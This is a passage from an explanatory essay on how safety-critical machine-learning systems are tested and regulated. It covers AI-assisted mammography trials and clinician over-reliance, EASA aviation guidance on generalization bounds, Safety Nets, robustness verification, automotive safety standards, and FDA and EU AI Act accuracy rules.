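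Trainees seem most at risk. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) found that AI assistance could lead to clinically important errors and that young pathologists were the most vulnerable. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they revised their readings of mammograms. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

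These are mostly reading experiments, in which no patient's health depends on the answer. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from everyday breast imaging. MASAI is reassuring because its readers worked with real patients and found more cancers with AI. If they sometimes relied on it too much, the benefits outweighed the harm on average. But some women may have had a cancer missed because a low score reassured the only reader, and the published totals don't count these cases separately.

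MASAI's design may also have protected its readers' skills. The readers rolled a die before each session to decide which group's examinations to read, so they still worked without AI in about half their sessions. A programme that used AI for everyone would not give them this practice. In a colonoscopy study, the rate at which doctors detected adenomas (growths that can become cancer) without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. That was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the fall.

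The operator also affects how accurate the software is. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and using it did not improve their biopsy decisions. The review recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's answer and the final decision for each patient. A hospital with these records could count how often clinicians changed a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the AI's answer, and put an upper bound on that rate.

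### Trials of software that keeps changing

MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. By then Transpara had reached version 2.1. In the Norwegian study, version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. One can object that the results of a trial this slow always apply to software that clinics have already replaced. Waiting also does harm, because radiologists are scarce. LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* quotes the president of the Royal College of Radiologists as saying that more than a fifth of Britain's breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030.

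The delay comes mainly from waiting for interval cancers, not from recruitment, because these cancers take two or three years to appear however many women take part. MASAI therefore released its results in stages, with an interim safety analysis long before the final one. The NHS carries out 2.1 million screenings a year, so it takes less than three weeks to screen as many women as MASAI enrolled. A national programme that randomized its clinic days could compare detection and recall rates for a new version within months.

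A trial tests both the software version and a way of working, in which a score decides how many people read an examination. If a new version gives high scores to at least as many cancers on stored mammograms, and readers respond to it as before, the trial's result probably still applies. The Norwegian comparison checks the first condition. Its results are encouraging for screen-detected cancers, but the share of interval cancers with a top score was 44.5% for the new version and 45.0% for the old, which gives no reason to expect fewer interval cancers. Stored images also can't show whether readers will respond as before. Readers might trust the software more as it improves, and miss more of its remaining errors.

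A clinic can also keep the tested version until there is evidence for the next one, within the rules on changing an approved device. EDITH's researchers intend to develop a method for monitoring AI after a national launch, and it will have to deal with updates. If each new version passes its test with a rate of interval cancers up to 20% higher than the last version's, three updates could raise the rate by 73% in total. Comparing every version with standard double reading would prevent this, but two people would still have to read some women's mammograms, so the software would save less labour.

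## What safety standards and regulators ask for

Regulators seldom set numerical limits like the 20% margin for interval cancers, which MASAI's researchers chose themselves. No binding rule for cars or diagnostic software requires a bound on a network's error computed from its training data, although US rules for some imaging software require confidence intervals from test data. The clearest demand for a generalization guarantee is in aviation guidance that is not yet legally binding.

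### An objective for aircraft

In 2024 EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published guidance on machine learning in aviation. Its objective LM-04 reads: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." The applicant is the company seeking approval. By this EASA means a limit on the generalization gap $G$ that holds with a stated probability:

$$\Pr(G < \varepsilon) > 1-\delta$$

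The LM-04 bound, like the guarantees in earlier sections, assumes that the data represent future cases. LM-04 sets no value for $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$, so a company could state a correct bound of 40%. The safety assessment would then have to show whether the aircraft can tolerate it.

EASA gives a VC bound as an example, but says that theoretical bounds for large networks are often too loose unless the company has far more training data than it could reasonably collect. Until sharper bounds exist, EASA suggests computing a bound from test data. A company with enough test cases can therefore address LM-04 with the binomial calculation.

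Under another objective, LM-14, the applicant should verify the bound using the test data. An applicant that uses one test set for both objectives would be checking the bound against the same results that produced it. EASA also warns that reworking a network after a poor test may invalidate the test set, and the applicant would then need a new one.

Under further objectives, the test set should cover the whole operational design domain, and the evaluation should cover every pair of its parameters, such as fog with a low sun. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA suggests dividing the domain into small cells and checking each one, which becomes a major engineering problem as the number of parameters grows. Ten parameters with ten ranges each give 10 billion cells. Covering only the pairs takes 4,500 combinations,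 which is feasible. But a test set that covers every pair could still miss a combination of three conditions, such as the officer, hidden vehicle and gap in the traffic that were all required for Waymo's hand-signal crash.

Coverage also conflicts with the i.i.d. assumption behind the bound. If a test set has as many cases of fog at sunset as of clear weather at noon, its overall error rate does not estimate the error rate in use. The company has to weight the error rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs, or collect one test set for coverage and another for the bound.

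The rules are still changing. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes a formal rule proposal from November 2025 and a new draft of the guidance from June 2026, which was open for comment until 12 August. The industry is writing its own standard, ED-324, which is expected in December 2026 according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify learned systems.

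### A network checked at every point

One way to avoid a statistical bound is to test every possible input. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, do this for simplified versions of a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Engineers have already computed the best advice for each situation, but the tables that store it need at least 4 GiB of memory, and a current flight computer has 512 MB. Small networks can store the advice in much less space, but they get some of it wrong.

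A Safety Net corrects those errors in four steps:

1. Developers train small networks on the whole table, with nothing held out.
2. They run the networks on every entry and compare the answers with the table's.
3. They store each entry that a network gets wrong, with the right answer, in a smaller table.
4. In flight, the system looks in the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

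| | Horizontal advice (turn) | Vertical advice (climb or descend) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and smaller table together | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The networks alone are wrong on about 7,500 of 2.2 million entries for horizontal advice and about 814,000 of 36.5 million for vertical advice. With the smaller table of corrections, the system is wrong on none of them. No generalization gap remains, because the entries are all the inputs on which the system can act. A less accurate network would be just as safe but would need a larger table of corrections.

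EASA's new draft splits LM-04, its objective on generalization bounds, into two objectives. The first covers bounds stated before testing, and the second covers bounds verified afterwards. Christensen and colleagues argue that Safety Nets meet the second objective by construction, but they consider theoretical bounds for large networks still too loose to meet the first.

Real aircraft can also be between grid points, in which case the system uses the nearest point. The horizontal table has 41 bearings for the other aircraft. If the bearings are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so the one the system uses may be off by up to 4.5 degrees. At the table's maximum range of 56,000 feet, that is about 4,400 feet to one side. An earlier study proved agreement with the table across continuous regions, but only for a restricted set of encounters.

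The check also shows only that the system gives the table's advice, not that the advice prevents collisions. In the simplified horizontal system, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a version covering the full range of speeds and distances would have about 1.2 billion entries, compared with 53,792 in theirs.

### What one can prove about an image

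No one can check a camera network this way. Even at the size of a small image of a handwritten digit, with 784 pixels and 256 shades of grey, there are about $10^{1888}$ possible images. Using a coarser grid that reduces each pixel to black or white still leaves about $10^{236}$, too many for even a much faster computer to check. More fundamentally, nobody has a table of the correct diagnosis for every possible mammogram, like the table of right answers for collision avoidance.

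Robustness verification proves something narrower. It starts from one image $x$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, and tries to show that the network gives the same answer for every image that differs from $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in each pixel:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{whenever } |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i$$

One method gives each pixel a range of values and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's output. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for "no pedestrian", no change within the pixel ranges can alter the answer. The calculated ranges also include combinations of outputs that can't occur, so the method may fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Exact methods avoid this problem, but Christensen and colleagues note that the computation required by one well-known solver grows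 exponentially with the size of the network.

A robustness proof shows that the network gives the same answer for every image within $\varepsilon$ of the original, but not that the answer is right. If the network misses a pedestrian in the original image, verification can prove that it also misses her in every nearby image. Snow or a new scanner may change the pixels by far more than $\varepsilon$, and the proof does not cover such changes. EASA calls such formal methods promising for robustness but notes that they appear to be limited to "local evaluations".

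Developers can combine verification with a held-out test. Suppose the pedestrian network classifies 1,940 of its 2,000 test images correctly, and verification succeeds for 1,640 of those 1,940. Counting the other 360 test images as failures gives a failure rate of 18%, with an exact 95% upper limit of 19.5%. So, with 95% confidence, the network would classify at least 80.5% of new images from the same distribution correctly, and small changes to those images wouldn't alter its answer. The proof for each verified image is certain, but extending the result to new images still requires statistics and representative data.

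### Faults, limitations and safety cases

Carmakers work with several standards that cover different causes of harm, including ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could prevent the harm. These ratings determine the level of rigour the standard requires, from A to D. At level D, random hardware failures that could cause the hazard should occur less than $10^{-8}$ times per hour. As Kaindl and Kramer pointed out, software has no corresponding limit.

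ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a network overlooking a pedestrian in a dark coat. Developers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour and decide how much risk is acceptable. They then set a validation target, such as a number of hours to drive without a dangerous event, to show that the risk is low enough. The standard doesn't specify these numbers. If developers accept one dangerous event per million hours, for example, the rule of three gives a target of three million hours without one.

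ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers safety requirements for learned components, the management of their data, and the argument that their remaining errors are acceptable. It does not set a maximum error rate for a pedestrian detector. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) lists ISO/PAS 8800 among emerging standards for AI in autonomous systems.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is built around the safety case, a type of assurance case. NCC Group (2026), a security consultancy, defines an assurance case as evidence and arguments that support a claim. Its slides give the example of whether a car is roadworthy, and show a certificate from Britain's annual inspection, dated April 2025. The certificate is evidence that the car passed that day. Using it to support a claim about the car in December, after thousands more miles, requires an argument for why the April result is still relevant.

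A safety case for a robotaxi might divide the claim "this car is acceptably safe in Phoenix" into claims about detection, planning, braking and remote assistance. A generalization bound could support the claim about detection, but the developer would also have to explain why the test images represent Phoenix and what happens when detection fails. The UL 4600 standard lists many topics that a safety case must cover and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a minimum level of road performance. Koopman, who led the drafting, also proposed the constraints on harm to particular groups described earlier.

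The flexibility of a safety case is also a weakness, because a developer naturally looks for evidence that supports the claim. An assessor may check every argument carefully and still not notice that nobody considered a hazard such as an unlit traffic signal. Developers therefore need to update the case when something unexpected happens on the road.

### Approval of cars

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. These standards cover parts such as brakes and lights but not how well software drives. NHTSA does not test or approve driving software before release. It collects crash reports, investigates defects and can order recalls, as in the Waymo cases above. States can also require their own permits, which is how California could bar Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways.

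The European Union requires approval before sale, based mainly on the audit described earlier, with tests to confirm the audit's findings. Its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles also includes an indicative limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, although manufacturers may justify another measure. At an average of 25 miles an hour, this limit equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the American average of 1.09. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles meet the limit, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 750 million miles, almost three times Waymo's total. No manufacturer could drive that far before approval, so an authority has to rely mostly on the audit and indirect evidence.

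Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a standard with no numerical threshold. The careful-driver benchmark partly answers Koopman's objection to average-driver benchmarks, but it is harder to measure without separate mileage figures for careful drivers. The government plans to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

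### Evidence for diagnostic software

Most AI medical devices reach the American market after the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This does not usually require a randomized trial. The manufacturer may test the software on stored images and, if doctors will use its output, compare how well they read the images with and without it.

Federal regulations specify the test in more detail for some types of software. Programs that detect and help diagnose suspected cancers must be tested alone, using measures such as sensitivity and specificity. The test patients must represent the intended population, with enough cases from important subgroups and types of imaging equipment to estimate performance and confidence intervals for each. If the intervals are exact and nobody used the test cases to choose the network, each interval is a guarantee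 from held-out data. The rules do not set a minimum sensitivity, but they come closer to legally requiring a generalization guarantee than anything in the car standards.

Outsiders often can't see the results. The study of 691 FDA-cleared devices mentioned earlier also found that only about a quarter of the public summaries reported sensitivity. About 8% of the devices had data from prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time. The missing figures may be in the confidential submissions, but hospitals can't use them to compare products.

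Manufacturers normally need a new FDA review to make a significant change to a network. Since 2022, the law has also let them submit a predetermined change control plan for the FDA to review in advance, and changes within the plan need no new submission. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, a company could plan to retrain a mammography network for a new make of machine and release it only if it passes a specified test.

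Such a plan helps with the slow pace of trials, but repeated testing on the same data weakens the evidence. Suppose an updated network flags 90 of the 100 cancers in the test set. The lower 95% limit on its sensitivity is 83.6%. If the company expects to test ten updates on the same women and wants 95% confidence that all ten limits hold, the lower limit for this update falls to 79.8%. Even this correction is too small if each update's results influence the design of the next one.

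After release, manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. These reports are a poor way to detect a fall in sensitivity, because a missed cancer may not be discovered for a year or more, and even then no one may connect it with the software. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers plan to monitor performance in use. Detecting a fall in sensitivity this way takes a long time unless clinics pool their diagnoses, as the earlier example of a clinic with 30 cancers a year showed.

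### Accuracy in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. In the instructions for use, providers must declare the level of accuracy and how they measured it. Another article requires them to test against thresholds set beforehand, including probabilistic ones. Neither article gives a number or requires a confidence interval. A provider could declare 90% sensitivity after testing on ten cancers or ten thousand, unless a technical standard or an assessor requires more.

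In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the later date applies to most diagnostic software, because such software counts as high-risk if European medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to the group of products to which Article 15 does not apply directly.

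Cars and aircraft are already in that group, so Article 15 does not become binding on robotaxis on either date. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Aviation rulemaking is further along, and EASA presents its 2025 rule proposal as a response to the Act.

### Who measures what

| Rule or method | What is quantified | On what data | By whom |
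|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's LM-04 (guidance) | Generalization gap, with no fixed limit | Training data or held-out cases | Applicant, for EASA to review |
| Safety Nets | Every disagreement with a table of right answers | The whole grid of inputs | Developer |
| Robustness verification | Whether small changes alter an answer | Selected images | Developer |
| ISO 26262 | Hardware failures per hour | Failure data for parts | Carmaker and suppliers |
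| ISO 21448 | Risk, against a limit the developer sets | Tests, simulation and driving | Carmaker |
| UL 4600 | Whatever the safety case needs | Any relevant evidence | Developer and independent assessor |
| EU vehicle approval | Deaths per hour, with an indicative limit | Tests, simulation and driving | Manufacturer and approval authority |
| FDA rules for cancer-detection software | Sensitivity, specificity and their intervals | Representative patients and subgroups | Manufacturer, for the FDA to review |
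| AI Act, Article 15 | Declared accuracy, with no fixed limit | Provider's tests | Provider and, for most diagnostic software, an outside assessor |

In nearly every row, the company that wants to sell the product also collects the data. A valid bound can still mislead if the test set was badly chosen, so an assessor has to check both the calculation and how the company chose its test cases.

### Rules about process and rules about numbers

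The best argument for regulating the process is that the necessary numbers are often impossible to obtain. Three million error-free tests is a demanding requirement for one detector, and each update may require a new test. A regulator that insisted on such a test would either ban the product or accept a figure based on doubtful assumptions. Reviewing how a company labels its data, handles updates and investigates incidents can reveal problems that no error rate would, such as scanners that store images with black and white reversed.

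The National Academies' 2025 report sets out a research agenda for the safe use of machine learning. According to the report, deep learning cut the error rate on ImageNet photographs from 26% to less than 3%. That is still far above the braking example's target of one wrong decision in a million. If regulators required every network to meet that target on its own, they would rule out systems in which a backup catches nearly all of the network's mistakes.

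But a company can follow a careful process and still produce a network that misses one cancer in five, and only measurement will reveal this. Outsiders can also use measurements to compare products and notice when one gets worse, which is difficult if the evidence is a confidential file describing good practice. Kaindl and Kramer's proposal to put an error bound into the hazard analysis would also require a company to state how much it relies on the network and how much on the backup.

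EASA requires more evidence the more people rely on the system. An AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, though EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. This exemption is sensible for a tool that drafts a maintenance schedule for an engineer to check. Extending it to mammography would be risky, because radiologists who see a wrong suggestion make more errors than they would alone.

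Regulators could set numerical targets for failures that are frequent enough to test, such as missed cancers on each common make of machine or entries into closed freeway lanes, and rely on process requirements for the rarest ones. One test could require a car to encounter 300 closures without an entry, the number calculated earlier. A car that failed would clearly not be ready for freeways, though passing would not establish that it is safe overall.

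A regulator could also keep a secret test set, so that developers can't choose easy cases or train on the answers. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality puts one network's true error rate at most 1.2 percentage points above its measured rate. If 100 networks are tested and all 100 limits must hold at once, the margin grows only to 1.9 points. The calculation assumes that no submission depends on earlier results, which is harder to ensure once companies learn why their networks failed.
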